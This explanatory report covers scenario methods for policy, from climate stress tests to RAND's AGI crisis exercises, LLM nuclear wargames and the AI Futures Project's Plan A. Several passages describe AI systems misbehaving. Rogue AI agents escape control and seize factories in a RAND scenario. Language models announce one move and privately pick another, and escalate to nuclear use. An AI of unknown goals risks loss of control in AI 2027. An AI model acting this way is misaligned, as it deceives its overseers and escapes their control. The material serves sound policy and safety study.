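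The Bank of England chose three of these scenarios and added detail, such as the output of 59 sectors of the British economy. It then asked the largest British banks and insurers to estimate their losses over thirty years. The banks accounted for about 70 per cent of bank lending to British households and businesses.

| | Early Action | Late Action | No Additional Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate policy tightens | From 2021 | After 2030 | Never |
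| Carbon price in 2050, per tonne | Just under $900 | Over $1,000 | No rise from about $30 |
| Warming by 2050 | 1.8°C | 1.8°C | 3.3°C |

Warming of 3.3°C is far more than scientists expect by 2050. The Bank used a severe estimate of warming and brought forward damage that could occur between 2050 and 2080, so that the worst effects would fall within the scenario's thirty years. This lets commercial banks test themselves against a distant danger, but people could easily mistake the result for a forecast of 2050.

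The Bank of England's *Results of the 2021 Climate Biennial Exploratory Scenario (CBES)* (2022) reports that Late Action hurt the banks most. Their loan losses more than doubled, rising by about £110 billion, with 40 per cent of the increase in the first five years after policy tightened. The increase was 30 per cent larger than in Early Action because the sudden change in policy causes a recession, though warming by 2050 is the same in both scenarios. No Additional Action hurt the insurers most. Life insurers' investments lost just over 15 per cent of their value, and British general insurers' yearly losses rose by about half. Green Alliance's *Bank of England's Climate Biennial Exploratory Scenario* (2022), a summary by a British environmental think tank, puts banks' and insurers' total losses in that scenario at £334 billion by 2050.

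These figures are very uncertain. Different banks estimated losses on the same corporate customers, and the most cautious estimates were on average about ten times the least cautious. Many firms had bought their models from the same few suppliers. Insurers that corrected for the models' limits usually found much larger losses, and the Bank's staff thought British insurance claims could rise by up to four times as much as firms had reported. The Bank told firms to assume that they would keep the loans and investments they held at the end of 2020. This assumption probably overstates the losses, since a bank can stop lending to coal mines, but the exercise also left out trading losses, war and mass migration.

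Comparing the totals can also mislead. Banks' loan losses were only about 50 per cent above normal in No Additional Action, less than in Late Action, but the totals leave out the costs of warming after 2050, which keep growing. The difference between the scenarios almost disappeared when the Bank's staff corrected some of the gaps in the banks' modelling.

The best finding was about the combined effect of the firms' plans. The firms said that in No Additional Action, about 7 per cent of the British households they covered might have to go without insurance and might then struggle to get a mortgage. Banks and insurers also planned to withdraw from oil, gas and mining in all three scenarios. Each firm could reasonably do this alone, but if all of them did it before there was enough renewable energy, the country could run short of power, a risk that a bank testing only its own plan would miss.

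It is less clear that the test changed any decisions. Firms broadly followed their existing climate plans in every scenario, and the Bank of England found that they struggled to work out their responses, partly because they had to guess the details of government policy. The Bank did not use the results to set the capital that firms must hold against losses, but it says the exercise spurred firms to improve their data and risk management. That was a reasonable use of the test, since it showed that firms could not yet measure the risk well.

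### A faulty link in the chain

Estimates of physical risk need a damage function, a formula that turns changes in the weather into lost income. For the fifth version of its long-term scenarios, published in November 2024, the NGFS took one from an April 2024 paper in Nature. Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) had studied past weather and incomes in more than 1,600 regions. They estimated that climate change would cut global income by 19 per cent within about 25 years, whatever happened to emissions.

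Nature published a correction to the paper in July 2024 because some figures appeared as decimals instead of percentages, according to Retraction Watch. In August 2025 it published two more serious critiques. One showed that the results depended heavily on economic data from Uzbekistan, which contained errors. Correcting them cut the estimated damage in 2100 by about two thirds and left it statistically indistinguishable from zero, according to *Too Big to Fail* (Pielke Jr., 2025). Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist and longstanding critic of RCP8.5, adds that the paper used that scenario for its projections. The other critique argued that the researchers had made their estimates look too certain by treating neighbouring regions as independent evidence, although they share weather and markets.

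The Potsdam researchers released a revised analysis that month and, after discussions with Nature, retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. They broadly agreed with the criticisms. In PIK's statement, *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025), they said that the changes were too large for a correction and that they planned to submit the new version for review. They stand by their main conclusions, that climate change does substantial economic harm and that this harm will cost more than preventing it, and say the wider literature supports them.

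The NGFS had put a warning on its website in August. On the day of the retraction, the NGFS (2025) told users to take the retraction into account when interpreting the fifth version of its scenarios. It promised a new method in the next long-term scenarios by the end of 2026 and said a new independent scientific committee would advise it. It said results that did not include the paper's damage estimates still stood. Emissions and the costs of changing policy were unaffected, except in one model run that fed damage back into the economy. The separate short-term scenarios were also unaffected, as was the Bank of England's exercise, which ended two years before the paper appeared.

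For about a year, all banks that used the damage estimates in the fifth version of the NGFS scenarios shared the same error, so agreement between their stress tests would have been falsely reassuring. But outsiders found the error because they could examine the data, and users could discard the damage figures and keep the emissions figures. If the NGFS had published only a total loss for each scenario, users would have had to discard everything.

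### What AI policy could copy

Climate scenarios depend on physics that nearly everyone accepts. Modellers disagree about how much a given amount of carbon dioxide warms the world, but they agree on the mechanism and can check their models against more than a century of thermometer readings. AI policy has no equivalent, because although researchers can measure the computing power that companies use and extend the trend, they have no agreed way to calculate what a given amount of it will let a model do or how much harm would follow. Some researchers propose testing models that forecast AI development as climate scientists test theirs. That would still leave the problem of predicting how societies will behave, which climate researchers have not solved either.

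AI policy could more easily copy the way climate projects share their data. For each new climate scenario, the project asked several modelling teams to produce their own figures. It then chose one version, called the marker, for climate centres to run. The others go into a database where researchers can look for variants. AI scenario sets are mostly stories with a few scores, and the scores differ between sets. The Government Office for Science rates capability from 1 to 5, while the Centre for Future Generations asks whether AI agents can speed up research at least threefold, so researchers can't combine results from tests that use the two sets.

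Climate scenarios have also been reviewed much more thoroughly than AI scenarios. The organisers of the newest climate set met in June 2023, sent a draft to about 80 advisers late that year, and opened another draft to scientists and users in May 2024. The journal then ran a public review of the paper before publishing it in April 2026. The British AI scenarios of 2023 and the Canadian AI scenarios had no comparable review.

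Widely reviewed scenarios may still be written by a narrow group. In *The World's Most Important Science Advisory Committee*, Pielke Jr. found that 16 of the 29 creators of a dataset for the new climate scenarios were affiliated with PIK or with IIASA, a research institute near Vienna. Other critics object that many IPCC scenarios keep poor countries poor throughout the century. Van Vuuren and colleagues take the point seriously but leave fairness to other researchers, because climate models respond to total emissions regardless of who produced them. A scenario set built for one purpose therefore misses what matters to some of its users. An AI scenario set written mainly by staff of a few safety organisations or companies would probably have the same fault.

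The main obstacle to copying the whole system for AI policy is that it is slow. The newest climate scenarios took about three years to get from the first meeting to the first full model runs, and British officials rewrote the government's AI scenarios after three years. Climate researchers can now get results sooner with emulators, fast programs that imitate the large models. *GCMagicc v1* (2026) describes one that projected the effect of countries' climate pledges as they stood on 30 June 2026, with and without the United States in the Paris Agreement. AI policy cannot have an emulator yet, because an emulator has to be trained on larger models that already work.

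Groups that write AI scenarios could agree on a list of variables. If the British, Canadian and European groups defined capability, access and human control in the same way and published their values for each year, a ministry could test a licensing law against all their scenarios at once, and other governments could check the result. This would take a few meetings and a shared spreadsheet. It would also show whether the groups disagree about the future of AI or only describe it differently.

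## Crisis exercises about advanced AI

Nobody has a computer model of how a government would behave in an AI emergency, so researchers have mostly used tabletop exercises, in which participants play officials facing a written crisis and talk through what they would do. RAND runs a large series called Infinite Potential about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI that can match people at nearly every intellectual task.

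### Two turns in two hours

The series adapts an older RAND method called the "Day After". In the sessions described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), 10 to 16 players act as the Principals Committee, the group of cabinet members who advise the American president on national security. A facilitator plays the national security adviser, who chairs the meeting. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise like the present. Players need no preparation.

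In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on what the intelligence agencies and the news are reporting. The players ask questions, debate their aims and the options their fictional staff have prepared, and agree on advice for the president. In the second turn, the crisis moves on and usually gets worse, and the players advise the president again. The facilitator then asks them to judge their first decisions with hindsight. Some groups also work out what the government should have done before the crisis began. Afterwards, RAND analysts search the notes for the judgements that decided the discussion, the capabilities the players wanted, and the plans they wished already existed.

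By autumn 2025 RAND had run 52 sessions of nine scenarios, according to Girven, a member of the team, who says their purpose is preparedness rather than prediction. In *"Day After" AGI Games*, RAND now puts the number in the hundreds.

### What the American players wanted

RAND ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months from spring 2025. It begins with a huge cyberattack on driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later the players learn that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls. The agents have spread through networks around the world and begun to take over factories.

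The players favoured very different responses depending on whom they suspected:

| Suspected attacker | Response | Role of China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and prevent further moves, for example against Taiwan | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
| Uncontrolled AI agents | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agents spreading | Necessary partner |

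A government can hardly mobilise against China and ask for its help in the same week. The players therefore wanted a way to identify an attacker much faster. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be infected, and planning how to disable dangerous robots. These robust options, which the players found without any formal scoring, are probably the most useful result of the exercise.

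All four groups also wanted a way to shut down particular machines without shutting down all of them, and a channel to China that was open before the crisis. They disagreed on some details. Some players thought citizens might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that this would wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

In Cyber Surprise, an exercise RAND ran six times in 2025, the United States discovers that China has an AI system that can find and repair software weaknesses. American spies begin losing access to Chinese networks. Cyberattacks then hit Taiwan and American banks, factories and telephone companies, just before a typhoon. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter article on RAND's report, describes the players as strikingly willing to escalate. Many wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or use the remaining access before it disappeared,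 and others raised the possibility of stealing the model. Yet they did not know whether China had ordered the attacks, lost control of its AI, or had nothing to do with them. They also lacked reliable information about how good the comparable American models were.

The seven Societal Warfare games, played between June 2025 and April 2026, begin with Chinese propaganda that exploits Americans' anger about AI and lost jobs, and end with physical attacks on AI infrastructure. According to RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on the games, the players struggled to tell protest from foreign interference in time to act. They also found that state and local officials might face the campaign first, without clear communication with federal agencies. The players thought the propaganda worked because its audience already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because it was convincing.

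RAND has grouped some of its other sessions by theme, with 26 games about loss of control over AI, played between June 2025 and February 2026, and 26 about economic disruption, played between April 2025 and May 2026. One scenario, Business and Civil Society, appears in both groups, so the two figures may include some of the same games. In the economic games, players in nearly every session warned that AGI could eliminate whole categories of jobs faster than retraining or unemployment schemes could respond. Income tax revenue would fall just as people needed more public spending. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on these games therefore recommends emergency spending powers that legislators approve in advance and that take effect when job losses pass a threshold. The trigger is automatic, like the reversed default for the transparency rules.

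Ten more exercises, with 119 participants, dealt with an AI-designed virus that escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. In *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report that the players' top priority was better disease surveillance and early warning. This is another robust option, because it would also help against a natural pandemic.

### Cabinets in Europe

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, July 2026) reports on exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members.

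Criminals in the scenario use FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, to launch large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded the model's developer, so acting against the company means admitting a mistake and harming a national champion. The government also has leverage over the company, but this becomes useless in the second turn, when a competitor releases an equally capable model that has few safeguards and that anyone can download.

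This design is clever because it tests one policy in two futures within a single afternoon. A minister who had spent the first turn negotiating restrictions with FlowGPT's developer would discover in the second that the plan depended on only one company having such a model.

The officials also lost time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem, because nobody had set a threshold beforehand. They had no reliable way to assess the model's risks themselves, so they depended on what the developer chose to tell them. They found that specific, practical information for the organisations most at risk was more useful than broad public warnings or silence.

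### Why the same gaps keep appearing

Players in different countries and scenarios kept finding that governments lacked agreed plans and clear authority to act, knew too little about what AI developers had built, and took too long to identify an attacker. This agreement is some evidence that the gaps are real, but it is weaker than it looks because the exercises all ask players what they are missing. RAND describes every Infinite Potential game as a future in which advances in AGI outpace governance, so the finding that governments are unprepared is partly a starting assumption. Robot Insurgency also withheld the attacker's identity in the first turn, so players were almost certain to ask for faster attribution.

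The unscripted findings deserve more weight. Cyber Surprise did not require players to attack China without knowing who was responsible, but many wanted to. Officials can learn from this that a plan for such a crisis needs a rule about how much evidence to demand before retaliating.

The wish lists are less useful for setting priorities. Smith and colleagues collected seven capabilities and five plans from four sessions, but do not say what any of them would cost or which ones the players would give up to get the others.

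Philanthropists paid for part of the work. RAND lists Good Ventures, Founders Pledge, Longview and Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, among the donors to both Robot Insurgency and the loss-of-control games. The Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn also supported Robot Insurgency. Several of these donors fund other work on catastrophic risks from AI. RAND says that donors have no influence over its findings. It paid for the societal and economic reports from its own resources, which include unrestricted gifts. Funding can still affect which crises researchers have time to write. A scenario in which officials panic, shut down useful systems and then learn that the danger was small would test the same plans for overreaction.

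### What the players bring with them

In Two Moonshots, an exercise that RAND ran six times, China announces a $200 billion project to build AGI within a year, and an American company says it has already built it and asks Washington for help. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found in *Infinite Potential* that the players' advice depended on how they defined AGI. Given the same briefing, a player who pictures AGI as a very good office assistant will see a trade dispute, while one who pictures a machine that can out-think every general will see an emergency.

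Prior beliefs matter most when evidence is weak, as it usually is in the first turn of an exercise. Suppose the clues in Robot Insurgency are twice as likely if China is behind the attack as if it is not. A player who starts out 80 per cent sure that China is responsible becomes 89 per cent sure and prepares for war. One who starts at 30 per cent rises only to 46 per cent, and may still prefer to call Beijing. If the clues were 50 times as likely, rather than twice, both players would end up above 95 per cent and could agree.

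The choice of players therefore matters. Smith and colleagues had 50 players across their four sessions, and 33 of them were analysts from RAND or other research organisations. In one session 11 of the 12 players were analysts, nine of them junior. RAND recruited officials partly through recommendations and partly from people who had already shown an interest in AI. Officials who think AGI is a fantasy are unlikely to take part, so the discussions probably leave out those who would tell the president to ignore it.

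### A race with rival teams

The Day After exercises have no opposing side. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams compete. Researchers began it in 2018 as free role-play and gave it fixed rules the following year, at a workshop in Oxford. Four or more teams play governments and technology companies, such as the United States, China, Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. They compete for researchers, computing power and data while trying to develop what the designers call radically transformative AI. They can also make agreements, spy on one another, pass policies or use military force.

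Facilitators ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, which took almost 200 hours in all, or between four and five hours each. Some patterns recurred:

- Teams stole each other's AI models or technical secrets in nearly every game.
- Companies told governments that safety mattered but often neglected it internally.
- Companies usually sided with their own country, and several teams often reached the most powerful AI at about the same time.
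- The side that was losing the race often attacked to stop the winner from deploying its system.
- Good outcomes almost always required rivals to cooperate, but they had trouble trusting agreements, and cheating was common.

These lessons come from an independent person's structured questioning of the game's three senior facilitators. That is better than having the facilitators write down their own impressions, but it still relies on their memories of games they ran themselves, and two of them may remember the same dramatic war. "Often" could mean ten games or thirty, and a record of how each game ended would have let readers check.

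The rules also settle some of the results in advance. In the game, AI progress continues at a similar pace to that of recent years or speeds up, so teams never face a future in which they race for transformative AI and it doesn't arrive. A player whose job is to win that race will also find reasons to race. As the facilitators ran more games, they became more worried about war between the great powers and came to think that a pact protecting each state's autonomy was essential. Those views may reflect how the world works or only how the game is designed.

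A smaller observation was that even American players were bad at switching quickly from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. If people have trouble imitating politicians they have watched for years, their imitation of China's leaders does not deserve much trust.

### What an exercise can test

Tabletop exercises are good at finding gaps in a government's plans. If ten people spend twenty minutes trying to work out who may legally switch off a data centre, the government has learned that it needs an answer, even though the crisis was invented. Exercises also give officials practice. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a July 2026 exercise about a Taiwan crisis in which members of Congress dealt with simulated AI-enabled cyberattacks.

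But an exercise can't show how likely a crisis is, because its author chose the crisis. AI companies run similar rehearsals. *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), an Axios report reprinted in Ya Libnan, says that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies have been privately working through the public and political backlash that might follow a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack. Many people in the industry told Axios that they expected a major event within six to twelve months. Events will show whether they are right, but the rehearsals are not evidence for their forecast. OpenAI told Axios that it does not treat its scenarios as inevitable.

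A Day After exercise also cannot show whether a policy would work, because the designers write the second turn before the players arrive. The AI agents spread through the world's networks whatever the players decided in the first turn. In a military wargame, by contrast, players can lose their fleet because of a bad decision.

As a partial remedy, Smith and colleagues suggest running Robot Insurgency again and giving the players some of what earlier groups had asked for, such as rapid attribution. If RAND gave rapid attribution to a random half of the groups and compared their decisions with the others', it would learn whether faster attribution changes what people do. But to learn whether any agency could trace such an attack in a day, somebody would have to stage one on a test network and time the investigators.

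### Language models as players

Researchers have begun to use language models as players because people are expensive and get tired. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games.

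Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do, and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. The 30 available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and occasionally an accident made a move more violent than the model had chosen.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times only because accidents escalated its moves. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

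Deadlines made a large difference to how GPT-5.2 played. In games with no time limit, it seldom used nuclear weapons and lost every game against a rival. When it knew the game would end at a set turn, it used nuclear weapons every time and won three quarters of its games. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the scenarios may explain part of the change. A defence ministry that tried GPT-5.2 as an adviser only in open-ended crises would have thought it cautious, which is a good reason to test an adviser, like a policy, in several scenarios.

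Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that such games show how language models behave but provide little evidence of how people would. The escalation does not surprise them, because the models learned from published writing on nuclear strategy, which is full of threats and resolve and has much less about backing down. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and models learn from those statements too.

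A War on the Rocks article offers a different explanation for escalation. In its simulation, two AI-run countries had a border dispute and set their own goals. They avoided war, and did so again after one received new tactical nuclear weapons. That country was then told to settle the dispute on its own terms, which led to nuclear use. The article suggests that the objectives set by the game caused the escalation, not the models' general disposition.

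They ran each version only a few times and admit that they cannot settle the matter. But the contrast with Payne's games is unlikely to be due to chance. If the true rate of nuclear use were 95 per cent, three games without any would occur about once in 8,000 tries. The cause is less clear, because their players also wrote their own moves, while Payne's chose from a list. Testing all four combinations of free or fixed goals and free or listed moves with the same models would separate the two explanations.

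The wording of the task also affects how models respond. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine models in the study answered when the same choice was a move in an academic game. A model's behaviour in a game may therefore be a poor guide to what it would tell a real general. Payne's models were also not the most capable versions available, as Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) points out.

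Panda and Reddie would rather use language models to help run games for human players, by drafting scenarios, checking them for contradictions and searching the notes afterwards. The War on the Rocks article replies that people and AI systems will probably make some future decisions together, so the AI's judgement is worth studying too. Language models have a more obvious role in exercises about uncontrolled AI. The players in Robot Insurgency wanted to know the rogue agents' goals, but the script didn't specify any. A language model could play those agents and respond to the cabinet's moves, but the designers would have to give it a goal, and that choice might decide how the game ends.

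## Writing out one AI policy as a detailed scenario

Scenario scrutiny starts with a policy and requires the writer to describe a future in which it works, whereas in a crisis exercise the designers write the future and the players choose the policy. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* set out the method in October 2025 and argued that many proposals for handling AGI would fail this test.

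Writers move the story forward by repeatedly asking what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor is doing what serves it best, given what the others are doing. If a company in the story obeys an expensive rule that it could quietly evade, the writer has to explain why, or let it cheat and follow the consequences. One reader objected that leaders such as President Trump often act on ego or whim. The project had allowed for this in a footnote, which says actors can behave against their own interests as long as the writer gives the reason.

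### Six faults it can expose

Some proposals are little more than slogans that sound good, which the project calls applause lights. Anyone writing a scenario about "democratic, multinational development of AGI" has to decide which countries vote, on what, and what happens when the government that hosts the laboratory loses a vote. Supporters who haven't settled these questions can use the exercise to work out answers.

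Other policies depend on a bad analogy. When earlier machines took people's jobs, new kinds of work appeared, so a government might plan to retrain people who lose their jobs to AI. In a scenario where AI can do all office work, the writer has to say what jobs these people retrain for. If they move into manual trades, AI researchers may soon design robots that can do those jobs too.

The project gives "Beat China in an AGI race" as its example of a goal whose consequences nobody has examined. It quotes the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, who asked what America would do with a one-year lead. America could sabotage the Chinese laboratories, threaten air strikes, sell China access, or enjoy the growth until China caught up. These options need very different preparations, so an official who hasn't chosen one can't say what winning would achieve.

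A proposal can also depend on people ignoring their own incentives. Countries that sign an AI safety treaty would otherwise be racing to develop AI, so they will probably look for ways around the treaty. Writers can find such hopeful assumptions by asking what would happen if, for example, a company's chief executive secretly wanted to be a dictator, or China had time to build its own chip industry.

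The project team found an inconsistency in its own draft. The team wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before AI became better than the best human programmers, but then realised that a dependable agreement would need ways to check for cheating, and much of that technology did not exist. They added a crash research programme earlier in the story, naming it after Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to develop Covid-19 vaccines. Finding this gap also changed what they wanted governments to do now. A list of load-bearing assumptions would probably have included verification too, but writing the story with dates showed how early the work had to begin.

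The last fault is missing the main problem. A law that makes AI developers liable for the harm their systems do is an example. In *AI 2027*, the project's forecast of a race to superintelligence, an American company uses an AI to speed up its research fifty-fold without knowing whether the AI's goals are safe. A Chinese rival is two months behind. The company must either continue and risk losing control of its AI, or stop and give up its lead. Liability might have prevented some risky product launches earlier, but it does not help with that choice.

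This conclusion depends heavily on the scenario. In the British Transformation Economy scenario, two companies control the technology, so victims would have two rich defendants to sue. The project accepts that somebody who mainly worries about criminals misusing AI would write a different story. It also accepts that liability can be a useful part of a larger package. For such a modest policy, it suggests looking for a scenario in which the policy makes a difference, then asking how likely that scenario is and how contrived the story had to be to reach it.

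The project acknowledges that the method has drawbacks. A story takes longer to read than a list of principles, and readers can get stuck on details that don't matter because the text doesn't show how sure the writer is of each one. Writers can grow more confident while glossing over parts they don't understand, and people tend to rate an event as more likely once they can picture it. The biggest risk is planning for only one future. The project therefore aims for policies that would also work in other plausible futures, which is partly why it writes several scenarios.

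### Testing the wording of a bill

The project credits Neil Chilson with earlier using scenarios to red-team AI legislation, or look for its faults as an opponent would. Chilson, a lawyer and computer scientist, heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute. According to *About Neil* (2025), a biography on Congress's website, he works there to create conditions in which AI can develop and thrive. The method therefore appeals to people who worry about too much regulation as well as to those who want more.

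A bill suits a detailed scenario because its wording is fixed. Suppose a bill requires any company that spends more than £50m on training a model to report serious incidents within three days. The writer follows a hospital that downloads such a model, adapts it to calculate drug doses, and harms several patients one weekend. The hospital did not train the model, so it has no duty to report. The developer has that duty but cannot see what happened. The bill's drafters could fix this by requiring whoever runs the model to report incidents, but would then have to check whether a village clinic could comply.

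### The Plan A deal

The AI Futures Project spent most of a year on its own example, *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026. Its announcement describes the plan as a recommendation and not a prediction. Without the plan, its authors expect superintelligence in 2030. In the story, an American election dominated by AI leads to a deal with China, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Larsen, a co-author, told Axios in *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread the change over perhaps a decade "as opposed to just a single year".

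Scott Alexander, who wrote some of Plan A's text but is not a listed author, explains the deal in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Neither country trusts the other, so each must be able to catch the other cheating. They start with the chips that train advanced AI. Only a few companies design these chips and only a few factories make them, so auditors from both countries can check that new ones go only to licensed buyers. Large data centres are hard to hide and sales records show where most other chips went, so *Introducing Plan A* estimates that 98.5 per cent of existing chips would be found. Both countries then move their chips into licensed data centres, where inspectors from the other side can check how the chips are used. The monitoring devices would take a year or two to develop.

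American and Chinese companies continue to train and sell AI, under a limit on its abilities that both governments raise at the same pace. The companies publish their research so that outsiders can spot dangerous work. In the mid-2030s, when AI is about as good as the best human experts, the governments stop raising the limit. They keep these systems in guarded data centres and use them to work out how to make more powerful ones safe. By then only 8 per cent of Americans have paid jobs, and a dividend from the AI economy supports everyone else, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of their podcast's interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's leader.

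The plan avoids a slowdown much longer than this because arms control agreements tend to break down. The last one limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired in 2026. A government that had hidden the missing 1.5 per cent of chips might also be able to build superintelligence in secret after a little more than a decade. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* (2026), an essay about the plan, describes the case of a secret Chinese project under a hydroelectric dam, which the plan's authors concluded would probably fail.

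The slowdown also creates a danger, because countries keep building data centres during it. Kokotajlo warns that if the deal collapsed, the race could resume with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. To guard against this, the scenario puts new data centres where the other side could destroy them. Dave Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* (2026) gives the examples of Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia.

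The authors don't expect governments to adopt Plan A. According to Friedman, individual authors put the chance at 3 to 15 per cent, and the project estimates a roughly 48 per cent chance that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Rodriguez and Cox give a higher range, 5 to 20 per cent, for the adoption of Plan A "or something like it". On Friedman's figures, the chance that governments adopt the deal and it lasts ten years without serious impairment is only about 2 to 8 per cent. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 per cent even if Plan A happens, but thinks every alternative is worse.

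The authors sketch those alternatives much more briefly. They are summarised in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026):

| Plan | What the United States does |
|---|---|
| A | Agrees with China to slow down |
| B | Sabotages rival projects to gain time |
| C | Uses up its lead over its rivals, roughly as in *AI 2027* |
| D | Races to superintelligence |
| S | Joins a shutdown of advanced AI development |

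The authors have some sympathy for Plan S but think that a complete halt would be unstable and hard to get governments to accept.

### Assuming the politics

Friedman objects that a scenario meant to stress-test a policy cannot assume the political change the policy depends on. The United States and China might both fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who keeps the lead. To attract China, Plan A gives it access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the terms Washington is most likely to reject. A deal that kept America ahead would look to Beijing like containment. Inspections would not give a country a reason to stay in the deal, even if they could detect violations.

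He also thinks the scenario gives each government the other's strengths. The American president quickly takes command of private laboratories and data centres, although Congress, the courts and the states could all obstruct this. China opens sensitive sites to foreign auditors. Friedman would start with smaller steps, such as crisis hotlines, limited inspections, and concessions that either side could withdraw.

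The authors reply that they made the assumption openly. The exercise assumes that America is wise and determined, but other countries must behave believably, which includes cheating when it benefits them. Mowshowitz quotes Kokotajlo's defence that it is "still good to recommend what would actually be good" to an audience that will probably not listen. Richard Ngo, who commented on drafts of the plan, objected that readers struggle to tell the hopes from the forecasts. Larsen pointed to a supplement that separates them.

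Declaring the assumption makes the exercise honest, and a president who already wanted a slowdown could learn a lot from it. But an official deciding whether to pursue the deal has to score the attempt, as with the compute limit in the worked example. The attempt will probably fail by the scenario's own odds, so much of its value depends on what a failed or partial attempt leaves behind. Ryan Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research argues that even a poor version would help, because verification and openness achieve a lot without the rest. A scenario in which Congress approves half of Plan A would be a good test of his claim.

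The Chinese side of the story is supposed to be realistic, so criticism of it is more damaging. Plan A expects China to join because it is losing the race. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), an essay on the LessWrong forum, doubts this. It puts the American lead at about eight months and points out that China is ahead in batteries, electricity generation, industrial robots and much else. An author of Plan A conceded that China would have much less reason to want a deal if it caught up, but added that America would then have more.

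Kokotajlo has since changed the order of events, and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, according to Rodriguez and Cox. His plan therefore no longer starts with the hardest negotiation. But it depends on his view that Chinese laboratories mostly build on American progress, so that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. If he is wrong, the United States would give up its lead before it had a deal.

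A reader of the project's announcement asked the equilibrium question about the American politicians in the story. If voters fear AI and dislike the companies that make it, a candidate could promise to take over the companies and would probably beat rivals who offered something more complicated. The reader could not find this possibility among the many that the authors consider.

### Who decides what the deal forbids

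In the story, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators think it is safe, but American regulators want to ban it, because they can't test a model in advance if it will later pick up new abilities. The president calls Xi Jinping, and they threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban if America adopts it too.

*Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A is only half of an agreement. The plan has detailed rules for finding chips and for destroying data centres, but no procedure for settling disputes that fall between the two. The World Trade Organization, by contrast, has a dispute process meant to produce results that differ from what the strongest country could impose. A government would want to know the rules before it put a growing share of its economy within a rival's reach. In the comments, the critic adds that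 nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a launch, whereas a president would have no equally clear sign that an AI project had become dangerous, and experts would disagree.

An author replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and still preferred a loose arrangement, though it would accept a better procedure if somebody proposed one. The author thinks research transparency and the threat to data centres would improve on the present even without a better procedure. That may be true, but by the standard of scenario scrutiny the loose arrangement leaves a serious gap, because the account of what happens next is that two leaders argue and the sensible one wins.

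The critic finds a similar problem with privacy. Under Plan A, nearly all AI use would run through data centres where inspectors could read it. A small share of the world's computing power is promised for private use, but the plan sets no penalty for a government that drops the promise. The author answered that Plan A would still work with far more private use and without its ban on new downloadable models, and that surveillance would be worse under most of the alternatives.

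### Better algorithms and a busy regulator

Counting chips restrains AI only while powerful AI requires many of them. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. If a new algorithm made training ten times more efficient, 0.5 to 1 per cent would be enough. One commenter on a LessWrong copy of the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that researchers will probably find such an algorithm, and that a plan requiring them to publish everything will spread it. The commenter wanted security clearances for AI researchers and criminal penalties for sharing what they learn.

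The authors reply that Plan A does try to slow this research. A company that must publish a better algorithm can't keep it from competitors, so it has less reason to look for one. They would rather AI improved through more chips, because algorithms, unlike chips, leak to secret projects. One author was open to stricter rules on researchers but feared these rules would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI. Another participant asked what secrecy would achieve if the American and Chinese governments both knew the algorithm, since each could then run it without telling the other.

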